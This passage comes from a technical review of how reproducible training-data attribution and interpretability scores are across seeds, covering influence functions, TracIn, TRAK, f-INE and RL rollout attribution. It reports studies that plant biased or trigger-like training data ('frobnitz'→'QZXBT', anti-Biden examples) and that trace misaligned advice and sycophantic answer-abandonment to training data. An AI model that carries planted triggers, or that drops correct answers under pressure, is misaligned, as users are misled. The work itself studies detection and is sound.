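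van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much these scores depend on choices that have nothing to do with the SAE. They changed the random draw of examples, the body of text, the model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of the descriptions. For each change they computed the intraclass correlation, which is much the same quantity as the seed-to-seed correlation *r*. The table gives their results for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, in that order. Simulation scores test predictions of how strongly a feature fires on each token, and detection scores test predictions of which passages it fires on.

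| What changed | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 |
| Body of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 |
| Describing model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 |

For both kinds of score, the ten features with the best descriptions in one draw of examples overlapped with the ten best in another draw from the same text about as much as chance would predict. The draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%. When a paper compares two SAE designs by their description scores, any difference it finds may therefore be mostly due to which examples were drawn.

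Some of the variation is legitimate, because a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. Low correlations can also arise when the sampled features are about equally easy to describe. Averages were much steadier. The mean detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four bodies of text. So the GPT-2 result from Gerasimov and colleagues is still informative. They found that perfect description scores were 4.5 times as common among stable features as among unstable ones. But a good score for one feature cannot replace a rerun, and descriptions can score well even for SAEs trained on a network with random weights.

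van der Ben and colleagues propose a gate of their own for these scores. Researchers would repeat the evaluation, usually with new draws, and treat the scores with caution if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5 or the overlap between top features is less than twice chance. The second threshold is very low. Two random lists of ten from 250 features share 0.4 features on average, so a list could pass even if nine of its ten features changed with every draw.

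## Training-data influence under retraining

Training examples, unlike SAE features, are the same in every run, so a researcher can compare two sets of influence scores without first matching examples between runs. But the influence these scores estimate depends on training, which varies from run to run.

For the auditor with the wrong drug dose and 1,000 training examples, training randomness turns the leave-one-out definition of influence into a difference between averages:

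influence of *z* = average loss without *z* − average loss with *z*

Suppose removing one document from the training data raises the loss on a test case by 0.002, averaged over training seeds, while the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference in that loss between one model trained with the document and one trained without it then has a standard deviation of 0.07, which is 35 times the effect. To reduce the standard error to half the effect for this one document, an auditor would have to train 5,000 models with it and 5,000 without it.

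Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy". Even a perfect influence estimate would correlate poorly with the results of a few noisy leave-one-out retrainings. Earlier studies found that influence estimates predicted such results poorly, and blamed the estimates.

### Three approximations and their random steps

Influence functions avoid retraining by using calculus. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), which applied this classical statistical technique to modern models, starts from a small change in how much one example counts in the training loss. The method works out how the trained weights would shift and extrapolates to full removal:

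change in weights ≈ (1/*n*) *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*)

Here *n* is the number of training examples, ∇ℓ(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on *z*, and *H* is the Hessian, which describes the curvature of the training loss. Multiplying the result by the gradient of the test loss gives the predicted change in that loss.

For example, a model might have a single weight, which it outputs as its prediction for every input. If the loss is half the squared error, the best weight is the mean of the training data, so training on 1, 2, 3 and 10 gives a weight of 4. The gradient for the last example is 4 − 10 = −6 and the curvature is 1, so the formula predicts that removing that example would change the weight by −6/4 = −1.5, to 2.5. Retraining on the other three examples actually gives 2. With 1,000 examples the error almost disappears, because the formula divides by 1,000 where the exact answer divides by 999.

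Nothing in this example is random. In a neural network, however, *H* has a row and a column for every weight, so researchers have to estimate its effect. LiSSA, a common procedure, does this in repeated steps, each using a sample of training examples. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) notes that memory limits can reduce the sample to a single example per step, which makes the estimate less accurate. EK-FAC uses a more compact approximation, but Vary and colleagues estimated its curvature from labels drawn at random from the model's own predictions. Bayesian influence functions, discussed in a later section, replace the inverse Hessian with samples of nearby weights. The gradients and curvature are also specific to one trained model, so retraining changes both.

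TracIn follows the training process instead. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, define an example's influence as the total fall in the test loss over the steps that used that example. If each step uses one example, these influences add up to the whole fall in test loss between the start and end of training. Measuring every step is impractical, so the usual version works from saved checkpoints:

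TracIn(*z*, *z*′) = Σ *η*ᵢ ∇ℓ(*w*ᵢ, *z*) · ∇ℓ(*w*ᵢ, *z*′)

where *w*ᵢ is the model's weights at checkpoint *i*, *η*ᵢ is the step size, and *z*′ is the test case. The score is high when a step that reduces the loss on *z* would also reduce it on *z*′, although an example can also score highly just because its gradient is large.

The original, idealised method depends on the order of the data. Suppose the training set contains two copies of a document. The first copy the model sees might lower the test loss by 0.5 and the second by only 0.1, because the model has already learned most of what the document teaches. Another shuffle could reverse their scores. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that this method will almost certainly score identical examples differently, even though their expected scores are equal. The checkpoint version gives both copies the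 same score because it ignores when the model saw them. But the checkpoints still come from one training run, and another run would produce different ones.

TracIn and leave-one-out measure different quantities. If the training set contains two copies of an example, removing one may have no effect because the other remains, but TracIn gives credit to both.

TRAK includes repeated training in the method itself. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, compute the scores in five steps:

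1. Treat the trained network as a linear model in which each example is represented by its gradient.
2. Multiply every gradient by a random matrix, which shortens it from millions of numbers to *k*.
3. Apply a known approximation to leave-one-out for logistic regression to the shortened gradients.
4. Repeat with several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and average.
5. Shrink all the scores towards zero, so that the smallest become exactly zero.

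The linear approximation in the first step causes an error that averaging does not necessarily remove. The second and fourth steps are random. The random projection adds an error of about 1/√*k* to the dot product of two nearly perpendicular gradients of length one. This is 0.022 for *k* = 2,048 and 0.007 for *k* = 20,480, both of which Vary and colleagues used in their experiments. Noise of this size can easily hide a faint similarity between a training example and a test case.

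In the fourth step, Park and colleagues average out training randomness. They reason that the training data cannot explain differences between models that differ only in their seed.

### Checking scores against retrained models

Because removing one example has such a small effect, researchers usually check influence scores by removing half the data at once. The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues also introduced. The auditor would draw many random sets of 500 examples from the 1,000, train a model on each set, and record its output on the dosage question. The auditor would also predict each model's output by adding up the influence scores of the 500 examples in its training set. The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and recorded outputs, averaged over test cases if there are several.

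A low LDS does not always mean that the scores are wrong. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes models that predict the result of retraining while allowing for interactions between groups of examples. One of them ranked the retrained outputs with a correlation of 0.738. Reducing its predictions to one score per group and adding these up gave an LDS of 0.386, because a sum could not express some of what the model had captured about the training data.

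The number of retrainings varies between studies. Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 subsets and averaged the five outputs. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) used 64 subsets with three models each. The benchmark in *dattri* (2024), a software library for data attribution, uses 50 models, each trained on its own random half of the data.

These choices affect the result because the retrained outputs are noisy too. Vary and colleagues treat each output as the average over all possible seeds plus noise. The noise has nothing to do with the influence scores, so it leaves the covariance between predicted and recorded outputs unchanged, but it increases the variance of the recorded outputs. The correlation therefore shrinks:

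observed correlation = noise-free correlation / √(1 + λ/*R*)

where *R* is the number of retrainings per subset, and λ is the variance due to the seed divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. The table applies the formula to Vary and colleagues' three values of λ from the first section, each a median over test cases.

| Data and model | λ | Correlation left, *R* = 1 | *R* = 5 | *R* = 20 |
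|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 48% | 77% | 92% |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 small | 0.39 | 85% | 96% | 99% |
| QNLI questions, BERT | 0.19 | 92% | 98% | over 99% |

The formula is for ordinary correlation, while the LDS uses ranks, but across 220 settings the two differed by only about 0.02 at most.

Suppose a method's scores for the CIFAR-10 classifier have a noise-free correlation of 0.5 with the retrained outputs. A study that retrained once per subset would report a correlation of about 0.24, and one that retrained five times per subset would report about 0.39. A reader comparing the two papers might conclude that the second used a much better method, even though both used the same one. Comparisons within one paper are safer because they use the same retrained models for every method, so the noise lowers the correlations by a similar factor.

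Keeping 95% of the correlation on CIFAR-10 would take 32 retrainings per subset, or 3,200 models for 100 subsets. Vary and colleagues use fewer retrainings by estimating the noise variance and subtracting it. If the variance due to the choice of subset is set to 1, the differences between two retrainings on the same subset show that a single retraining has a noise variance of 3.43. The average of two retrainings therefore has a variance of 1 + 3.43/2 = 2.715. Subtracting half of 3.43 leaves 1, the variance that noise-free outputs would have. On CIFAR-10, this correction with two retrainings per subset left much less bias than plain averaging over 20.

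A researcher who only wants to reproduce the usual five-retraining LDS can use two retrainings per subset with the same kind of correction, which gave equal accuracy with two to five times fewer models in total.

### What disagreement between score runs predicts

The influence scores are also noisy, and the same formula applies. If *c* is the ratio of noise variance to signal variance in the predicted outputs, the correlation for scores averaged over *E* runs is 1/√(1 + *c*/*E*) times the correlation for noise-free scores.

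The correlation *r* between two runs' predicted outputs across subsets equals 1/(1 + *c*), so averaging more runs can raise the correlation with retrained models by a factor of at most 1/√*r*. For example, if a single run has an LDS of 0.30, already corrected for retraining noise, and *r* is 0.5, averaging could raise the LDS to about 0.42. Any further increase toward 1 would require a better method.

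Vary and colleagues tested such forecasts on several influence methods. They predicted the LDS of larger averages from two runs, to within 0.008 on CIFAR-10 and QNLI and 0.005 on WikiText-2. The exception was TRAK with one model per run on CIFAR-10, which was so noisy that the forecast needed five runs.

An auditor whose scores fail a reproducibility gate could therefore use the first few runs to decide whether to do more. At *r* = 0.5, averaging is well worth trying. At *r* = 0.95, averaging can improve the LDS by less than 3%, so a poor LDS must have another cause.

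### Influence as a hypothesis test

Another response is to build the noise into the definition of influence. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) begins with an experiment on handwritten digits that swapped two images in the training order and left the rest unchanged. One image had a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later. Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK each selected sets of influential images that overlapped little between training runs with different shuffles.

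They propose asking how easily an observer could tell whether a model had trained on an example. Imagine many models trained with the example and many without, and record the test loss of each. The observer sees one loss and uses a cut-off to guess which group it came from. Let *α* be the share of models trained with the example that the observer misclassifies, and *β* the share of models trained without it. The influence is

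μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − *α*) − Φ⁻¹(*β*)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. If the losses in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, μ is the gap between their means in standard deviations, whatever the cut-off. The document that shifted the loss by 0.002 against a spread of 0.05 would have a μ of 0.04, so an observer could do hardly better than guess.

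A single number does not always describe an example's influence adequately. Suppose removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of training runs and otherwise has no effect. The average effects are equal, but a developer who trains once would rather remove the first example, while one who trains many models and keeps the best would rather remove the second. Panda and colleagues prove that when training consists of many similar small steps, the two error rates approach those for telling two normal distributions apart, so it makes sense to rank examples by μ in that case.

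Estimating μ directly would take hundreds of retrainings, so the f-INE algorithm uses a single run. At each checkpoint, it compares the test case's gradient with the gradients of two batches, only one of which includes the training example. It then treats the two sets of similarities as if they came from the two groups of retrained models. This substitution is the weakest part of the method, because variation between checkpoints in one run may not resemble variation between seeds. The algorithm also tries many cut-offs and reports the largest μ, which tends to exaggerate small differences.

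Panda and colleagues compared f-INE with LESS, a version of TracIn for large language models that averages gradient similarities over checkpoints. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on instruction data that included 50 examples written to make it more negative about Joe Biden, and did the same for abortion. In the Biden test, the top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the planted examples, compared with 44% for LESS. They measured stability by dividing the standard deviation of each example's score across three training seeds by the absolute value of its mean. Averaged over the whole dataset, this ratio was 64% lower for f-INE than for LESS.

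The stability figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it divides the standard deviation by the mean, and the result can be large just because the mean is close to zero. For example, scores of 0.01, −0.01 and 0.03 have a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.02, which gives a ratio of 2. Adding 1 to every score lowers the ratio to 0.02 without changing how the examples rank. LESS scores can be close to zero (LESS gave one planted example 0.04, where f-INE gave 2.64), while choosing the largest μ keeps f-INE's scores away from zero. The ratio could therefore favour f-INE even if the two methods ranked examples equally consistently. The planted examples are a better test, because a method cannot find them just by giving stable scores.

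### When the spread is part of the answer

f-INE compares two distributions of trained models but reduces the comparison to one number. Distributional attribution, the alternative target from the first section, keeps the whole distribution. Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest several ways to measure how it changes, including the change in the mean, the change in the variance, and the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far one distribution would have to move to become the other.

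Suppose that every model trained with a particular document recommends a dose of 5 mg. Without the document, half of the models recommend 0 mg and half recommend 10 mg. The mean is still 5 mg, so the document's mean influence is zero. But the variance rises from 0 to 25 mg², and the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 5 mg. An auditor who only averaged over seeds would call the document irrelevant, even though the models agree only when it is included.

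Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a milder case in a small regression problem with one input variable. Change in the mean and Wasserstein distance ranked different training points as most influential. Removing the point ranked first by Wasserstein distance shifted the mean prediction only modestly but made the retrained models' predictions much less certain. On handwritten digits, they used influence functions to choose training images whose removal should reduce the variance of the output, and retraining without those images did reduce it.

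The classical derivation of influence functions assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, which is not true of neural networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove, without this assumption but under certain conditions on training, that each seed's influence function approximates how removing an example would change the model trained from that seed. Disagreement between seeds may therefore reflect real differences in how the removal affects each model. A researcher can train several models on the full data, shift each by its own influence function, and treat the results as approximate samples of models trained without the example.

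Influence scores may differ between seeds because the effects themselves differ. If removing a document raises the loss by 0.1 in half of the models and lowers it by 0.1 in the other half, an exact method should give opposite scores to the two groups. Requiring seeds to agree would reject these scores as noise. For claims about the distribution of effects, a better test would compare two batches of seeds and require a similar spread of scores in each. This takes many runs, since for normally distributed outputs the standard error of a variance estimate is 47% of the true variance with ten seeds and 20% with 50.

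### Leave-one-out with 50 paired seeds

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) adopted the idea of averaging over many seeds to check influence scores against leave-one-out retraining. Its method compresses stored gradients to allow larger random projections than LoGRA, an earlier method. For the check, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 1,024 text sequences. They chose 50 sequences at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they then trained one model on all the data and 50 models each leaving out one of the chosen sequences, which made 2,550 training runs in total.

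Within each seed, all 51 models had the same initial weights and the same order of data. When a sequence was missing, its batch contained seven examples instead of eight, and the other batches stayed the same. This pairing cancels much of the seed noise if two models with the same seed stay similar throughout training. In the earlier example, if the two paired losses had a correlation of 0.99, the standard deviation of their difference would fall from 0.07 to 0.007, and the auditor would need 50 pairs instead of 5,000 models of each kind.

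Li and colleagues averaged both the measured effects and the influence scores over the 50 seeds. For each of 487 test passages, they correlated the ranks of the two across the 50 removed sequences. The mean correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA, each with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.012. The intervals come from resampling the test passages, so they do not cover variation from the choice of the 50 removed sequences.

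The correlation of 0.397 may fall short of 1 partly because the measured effects are still noisy. Splitting the 50 seeds into two halves and correlating the effects from each would show how much noise remains. If the effects averaged over all 50 seeds had a reliability of 0.5, even perfect scores could reach a correlation of only about 0.71 with those averages.

Removing many examples at once gives a larger signal, though it tests a different claim. In another experiment, on a corpus of 232,585 sequences, Li and colleagues removed the highest-scoring sequences for each of ten test passages and retrained with three seeds. Removing 128 sequences showed no clear difference between LoRIF and LoGRA. Removing 25% of the corpus raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 13.1 for LoRIF and 12.7 for LoGRA, and the confidence interval for the difference just excluded zero.

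### Stable methods that disagree

In the October 2026 tabular study by Bouadi and colleagues, the generator recorded the mechanisms behind each training task, such as missing values or a shortcut (a misleading cue that happens to predict the answer). The table's stability columns give the agreement across seeds and checkpoints, first for individual task scores and then for totals by mechanism. The researchers also measured how common shortcut tasks were in each method's top 5%, compared with the whole corpus, when the methods were used to explain the model's performance in the presence of shortcuts. The last column shows how much more performance fell when they removed each method's highest-scoring shortcut tasks than when they removed random ones.

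| Method | Stability, tasks | Stability, mechanisms | Shortcut tasks in top 5% | Extra fall in performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.60 × | 0.030 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.81 × | 0.023 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 | 1.10 × | 0.008 |
| Similar representations | 0.70 | 0.72 | 1.00 × | −0.002 |

If the noise in the scores were independent across tasks, it would largely cancel in a sum over hundreds of them. Summing the scores improves stability only slightly, which suggests either that tasks with the same mechanism share some of their noise, or that the mechanisms differ so little in average influence that a little noise can still reorder them.

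Influence functions and TracIn were both fairly reproducible, yet they selected different tasks. TracIn's top 5% contained more shortcut tasks, but removing the shortcut tasks that influence functions ranked highest did more damage (0.030 against 0.023). That difference is too small to show which method is better, given how few random removals the study ran. More reruns would not make the two lists converge, because TracIn measures how much a task reduced the loss during training, while influence functions estimate what would happen if the task were missing.

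## Tracing a planted behaviour to reinforcement-learning rollouts

The training examples in the previous section existed before training began. In online reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its training examples during training. It answers prompts, a scoring rule rewards some of the answers, and an update makes similar answers more likely. Each answer is called a rollout. Removing a rollout changes the next update, so the model generates different rollouts in every later round.

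*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines influence as the effect of removing a training sample and replaying the rest of training, including the changes in later data. On two simulated walking robots, TracIn's gradient similarities poorly predicted the results of retraining (LDS of 0.055 and 0.138). *A Snapshot of Influence* introduced attribution for online RL, and researchers already act on influence scores for RL data. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes using them to filter rollouts before they update a language model, so a wrong score would change the model as well as mislead whoever reads the score.

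Two RL runs with different seeds generate different rollouts, so they have no common items over which to compute *r*. A reproducibility gate can compare only summaries, such as how well a method finds the rollouts that taught a behaviour. Measuring this requires a case where those rollouts are already known.

### A behaviour with a known cause

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, built such a case and released it as BehaviorTrace, a set of tools for testing attribution methods. Nautiyal first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, for 200 steps on ten examples linking the made-up word "frobnitz" to the string "QZXBT". Nautiyal then used RL to reward rollouts that showed the planted behaviour, and these rollouts served as the ground truth. By step 100 of RL, the behaviour was 82–93% saturated.

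A rollout can be rewarded without having taught the behaviour, so Nautiyal also tested the cause by leave-out retraining in a closely matched setup, which confirmed it. The causal claim holds given the ten supervised examples, because they started the link that RL strengthened.

Nautiyal rebuilt and retrained the model with three seeds. A further run was invalid because it had silently resumed from a checkpoint of an earlier, interrupted attempt and mixed files from both. It still passed a simple check that training had happened, so an agreement gate would have counted it as an independent run. BehaviorTrace now checks that each run starts fresh and that the number of rollouts matches the number expected from the steps, prompts and rollouts per prompt.

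### Three seeds agree about the training steps

The easiest test was to rank training steps by their influence on the behaviour. Nautiyal tried the checkpoint version of TracIn, GAS and a TRAK-style estimator. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) introduced GAS because existing estimators gave too much weight to examples with large losses. GAS divides every gradient by its length, so only the direction matters.

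All three methods scored more than four times chance on all three seeds. A rule requiring the seeds to agree would allow the claim that these methods find the steps responsible for the behaviour.

As a control, Nautiyal then ranked the steps by gradient size alone, which uses no information about "frobnitz" and would give the same ranking for any other behaviour. Its precision, the share of its top-ranked steps that were responsible, was 0.422, 0.396 and 0.385 on the three seeds, or 4.2 to 4.5 times chance. It matched or beat the best targeted method on two of the three seeds.

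Nautiyal traces these scores to the difference between steps inside and outside a "trained window". Within the window, every method performed at chance. Picking steps from the window at random would have given a precision of 0.472, 0.468 and 0.432, the shares of its steps that were responsible, which is better than any method managed overall. The gate's pass is therefore wrong, because the seeds do agree, but about which steps trained the model at all.

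A researcher should check the highest possible score before setting a threshold. When 47% of the steps are responsible, even a perfect ranking reaches only 2.1 times chance, so no method could meet a requirement of three times chance within the window.

### Why gradient size picks out those steps

The explanation lies in GRPO, the RL algorithm that Nautiyal used. For each prompt, GRPO generates a group of *G* rollouts. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If rewards are either 0 or 1 and *k* of the rollouts earn a 1, the update for that prompt is

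update = [√(*k*(*G* − *k*)) / *G*] × (*s*₊ − *s*₋)

where *s*₊ is the average gradient of the log-probability for the rewarded rollouts and *s*₋ is the same average for the others. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved this identity, leaving aside GRPO's limits on how far the model may move.

With eight rollouts, the factor in square brackets is 0.50 when four earn the reward, 0.33 when one does, and zero when none or all do. So a step produces a large gradient when only some rollouts contain the planted response, because the reward differs between rollouts only in that case. Gradient size therefore marks the steps where the model was learning from the reward. If the reward favours the planted behaviour, many of those steps will be responsible for that behaviour.

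Dividing by the gradient's length, as GAS does, probably does not remove this problem. A zero gradient has no direction, and if the software assigns it a similarity of zero, that step will rank below every step with a positive similarity.

Judging by the formula, the mechanism appears somewhat more general than Nautiyal describes, who limits it to algorithms that divide by the group's standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division, squares the factor. The factor is then 0.25 for an even split, 0.11 for one success in eight, and still zero for unanimous groups. This sharpens the contrast between steps, so a test on Dr. GRPO would need the same control.

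Gradient direction can mislead just as consistently. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote five question sets in seven answer formats. After they corrected for noise, gradients from different question sets in the same format had a cosine of about 0.4, while gradients from the same questions in a different class of format had a cosine near zero. They also found that answers consisting of a letter were 3.7 times as common in the training data LESS had selected for a multiple-choice target as in the full pool, and that this pattern was stable across all three released seeds. Agreement between those seeds would support the claim that LESS finds examples with the right format, but not that it finds examples that teach the right skill.

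### Single rollouts, fluency and a second draw

An auditor usually wants to know which rollouts were responsible, as well as which steps. Nautiyal could not score the original rollouts because the training logs stored only hashes of their text. Nautiyal instead generated new responses from each of the three step-100 checkpoints and used AUROC to measure whether GAS scored responses with the planted behaviour higher than those without it. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen response with the behaviour outscores a randomly chosen one without it.

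By step 100, the model showed the behaviour most of the time, so responses without it had a low probability under the model. Labelling responses by whether they contained the behaviour had become almost the same as labelling them by whether they were fluent for the model. Ranking responses by their average log-probability per token did at least as well as every gradient method that Nautiyal compared on the same responses, for all three checkpoints. Nautiyal therefore subtracted the part of each score that a linear fit on fluency predicted, separately within each group of responses.

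After this correction, GAS scored 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 on the three seeds. Only the second and third scores were clearly above chance. Gradient size was also above chance on only two seeds, and neither measure beat the other on all three.

Nautiyal then generated a new set of responses from the second checkpoint without retraining anything. The GAS score fell from 0.624 to 0.526 and was no longer distinguishable from chance. A second set of responses from the first checkpoint scored 0.446, which again showed no signal.

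A gate requiring all three seeds to score above chance would correctly reject the claim that gradient direction identifies the responsible rollouts. The rejection does not show that direction carries no information, because a weak signal could also produce these results. A gate with only two runs could easily have gone wrong. If the researcher had used only the second and third seeds, the scores would have differed by just 0.005, and that agreement would have looked convincing.

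### What the confidence interval leaves out

Each seed's result came with a confidence interval from a bootstrap over the responses. To see what this covers, write the score as a sum:

score = long-run average + effect of the training run + effect of the draw + noise from individual responses

Every resample comes from the same checkpoint and the same draw, so the two middle terms never change and the interval reflects only the last term. A draw can have its own effect if, for example, several responses answer the same prompt, because an unusual prompt then shifts them all together. Resampling the responses as if they were independent hides this effect.

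*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mistake in tests of AI agents that operate computers. Intervals that resample only the attempts at each task badly understate the uncertainty, because tasks and their configurations differ in difficulty. The paper's remedy is a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples tasks, configurations and attempts. For BehaviorTrace, that would mean resampling training runs, then draws within runs, then responses within draws. This requires more than one training run, because resampling a single run always returns the same run.

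The reversed verdict is only modest evidence that the effect of the draw is large. On the third seed, the interval around 0.629 had a lower bound of 0.573, which implies a standard error of about 0.03. If the second seed's error was similar, noise from individual responses would produce a gap of at least 0.098 between two draws less than 2% of the time. But this was the larger of only two gaps, and the other, 0.040, is unremarkable. Nautiyal also notes that two draws per checkpoint cannot separate the effect of the draw from that of the training run.

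*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) gives a clearer example of variation between training runs. Mendi and Bent used RL to train a language model to decide when to speak up in a group conversation. To measure how much its decisions depended on its written reasoning, they either kept the first half of the reasoning or replaced it with filler, and compared how often the decision changed. Three training runs with the same reward but different seeds gave differences of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each was statistically significant in a test across conversations, with *p*-values of 0.020, 0.0015 and 0.00000025.

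Those tests support claims about three particular models. A claim about what the reward does would rest on only three data points, with a mean of 0.029 and a standard error of 0.053. Mendi and Bent therefore treat the training run as the unit of evidence. More conversations would have made each *p*-value smaller but would not have made the sign any more predictable.

### Tokens: the same sign, different sizes

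BehaviorTrace did find one signal on all three seeds. Nautiyal computed the gradient for the planted token alone and compared it with a target gradient taken from where the behaviour occurs in a response. Their cosine similarity ranged from 0.114 to 0.295. With a target made from an artificial continuation, it was near zero or negative, and on the third seed the gradients pointed in opposing directions.

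The whole-response gradient did not show this alignment, probably because the other tokens' gradients dilute it. Suppose a response has 200 tokens with equally long, mutually perpendicular gradients, and only the planted token's gradient aligns with the target. A cosine of 0.295 for that token shrinks by a factor of √200, to 0.021 for the whole response.

Whether this result passes a gate depends on what the runs must agree on. The sign was the same on all three seeds, but that alone is weak evidence, since three random signs would all be positive one time in eight. Nautiyal had set a stricter criterion in advance, requiring the interval for the in-context target to lie wholly above 0.05 and the interval for the artificial target to lie wholly below it. All three seeds met this criterion, so the two targets also ranked in the same order each time.

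Requiring similar magnitudes across runs would reject the result, because the largest cosine was 2.6 times the smallest. That is too strict for the claim that the planted token's gradient aligns with the behaviour in context. Nautiyal reports that the strength of the behaviour varied widely between runs, so there is little reason to expect equal cosines. The requirement would suit a tool that flags any token with a cosine above, say, 0.2, because a researcher who chose that cut-off on the seed with a cosine of 0.295 would miss much of the signal on the seed with 0.114.

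A pass is therefore correct for the narrow claim, but the result is not yet a method for tracing behaviours. The model uses the same row of weights to read a token and to predict it, and Nautiyal cautions that the result relies on this sharing. A behaviour that spreads across many words might leave no comparable signal.

### The checklist and the limits of a planted token

Nautiyal recommends six checks for anyone evaluating attribution in RL, all of which BehaviorTrace implements:

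- Compare the method with a ranking by gradient size alone.
- Before setting a threshold, compare it with chance and with the best possible score.
- Verify that the stored gradients cover the parameters and tokens involved in the behaviour.
- Build the target where the behaviour actually occurs.
- Control for fluency.
- Use several seeds and several draws.

Only the last is a reproducibility gate. The step-level result would have met it and failed the first.

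The evidence comes from one model, one RL algorithm, one planted token and three seeds. The rollout-level test covered only GAS at step 100, so the other estimators might do better on it. The fluency correction was linear, so a nonlinear dependence on fluency could remain.

The planted token makes the ground truth clear, but it also makes attribution unnecessary, since searching the rollouts for "QZXBT" would find nearly all the responsible ones. Attribution would be more useful for behaviours with no such marker, and success on planted cases may not carry over to them. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Models fine-tuned on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that a language-model judge rated most responsible reduced this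 to zero, compared with 12.2% using EK-FAC, the gradient-based method, and 13.9% after random removal. But for most behaviours that a model had learned from ordinary fine-tuning data, such as telling users that their feelings are valid, none of their methods beat random removal. The main exception was refusing harmful requests.

Some behaviours may not come from a small set of training examples. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied a model trained on about 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training made the model abandon correct answers under pressure more often (32% of the time, up from 12%), although the data contained no overt examples of this behaviour. Removing up to 60,000 pairs, chosen by an attribution method, had little effect. If thousands of examples each contribute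 a little, two runs can produce different top-ten lists without either having missed an example with a large effect. An agreement gate would be right to reject both lists, but more runs would not produce a better one.

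## Influence estimates from Langevin sampling

Langevin sampling estimates influence by adding noise to a trained model's weights and recording how the losses on different examples change together. This avoids the inverse Hessian that classical influence functions need, but the noise adds randomness to the estimates. The method comes from Bayesian statistics, where researchers have checked agreement between independent runs since the 1990s.

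The usual procedure, stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), starts at the trained weights *w*\* and repeats one update:

*w* ← *w* − (ε/2)[*nβ* ∇*L*(*w*) + γ(*w* − *w*\*)] + √ε ξ

Here ∇*L* is the gradient of the average loss on a small random batch of data, and ξ is a fresh normally distributed random number for each weight. The first term in the brackets moves the weights towards lower loss, and the second pulls them back towards *w*\*. The researcher chooses the step size ε, the inverse temperature *nβ* (how strongly the loss counts) and the localisation γ (how strong the pull back is). With small steps and enough of them, the weights should visit each setting with a frequency proportional to

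exp(−*nβL*(*w*) − (γ/2)‖*w* − *w*\*‖²)

The weights after each update are one draw, and a sequence of draws is a chain. One run of the method usually combines several chains.

### Three estimates from the draws

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, define the influence of training example *i* on test case *j* as

BIF(*i*, *j*) = −Cov(ℓᵢ(*w*), ℓⱼ(*w*))

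where ℓᵢ and ℓⱼ are the losses on the two examples and the covariance is over the draws. Suppose that over four draws a document's loss is 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.6, while the loss on the auditor's dosage question is 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.4. The covariance is 0.047, so the influence is −0.047. A negative value means that the document helps. Giving it more weight in training would make draws with a low loss on it more common, and the question's loss is also low in those draws.

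The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how tightly the data constrain the weights. If the data determine all *d* weights, the coefficient is *d*/2, and each direction in which the weights can change without affecting the loss lowers it. For example, if a model has two weights and the loss depends only on their sum, the coefficient is 1/2 instead of 1. The estimate is *nβ* times the difference between the average loss over the draws and the loss at *w*\*.

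Susceptibilities measure how one part of a model, such as an attention head, would respond to a change in the data. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) let only that head's weights vary. They subtract the model's usual loss from its loss on other data, such as computer code, and take the negative covariance of this difference with the usual loss.

Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for individual tokens in a small two-layer transformer and looked for the main patterns across heads. In the second layer, one pattern common to all the heads accounted for 99.1% of the variance. The next accounted for only 0.4%, but it separated the heads that continue repeated sequences from the rest. Two runs could therefore correlate at about 0.99 even if this second pattern were pure noise. The separation appeared in all four models they trained with different seeds,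 which is better evidence for it than a high correlation between runs.

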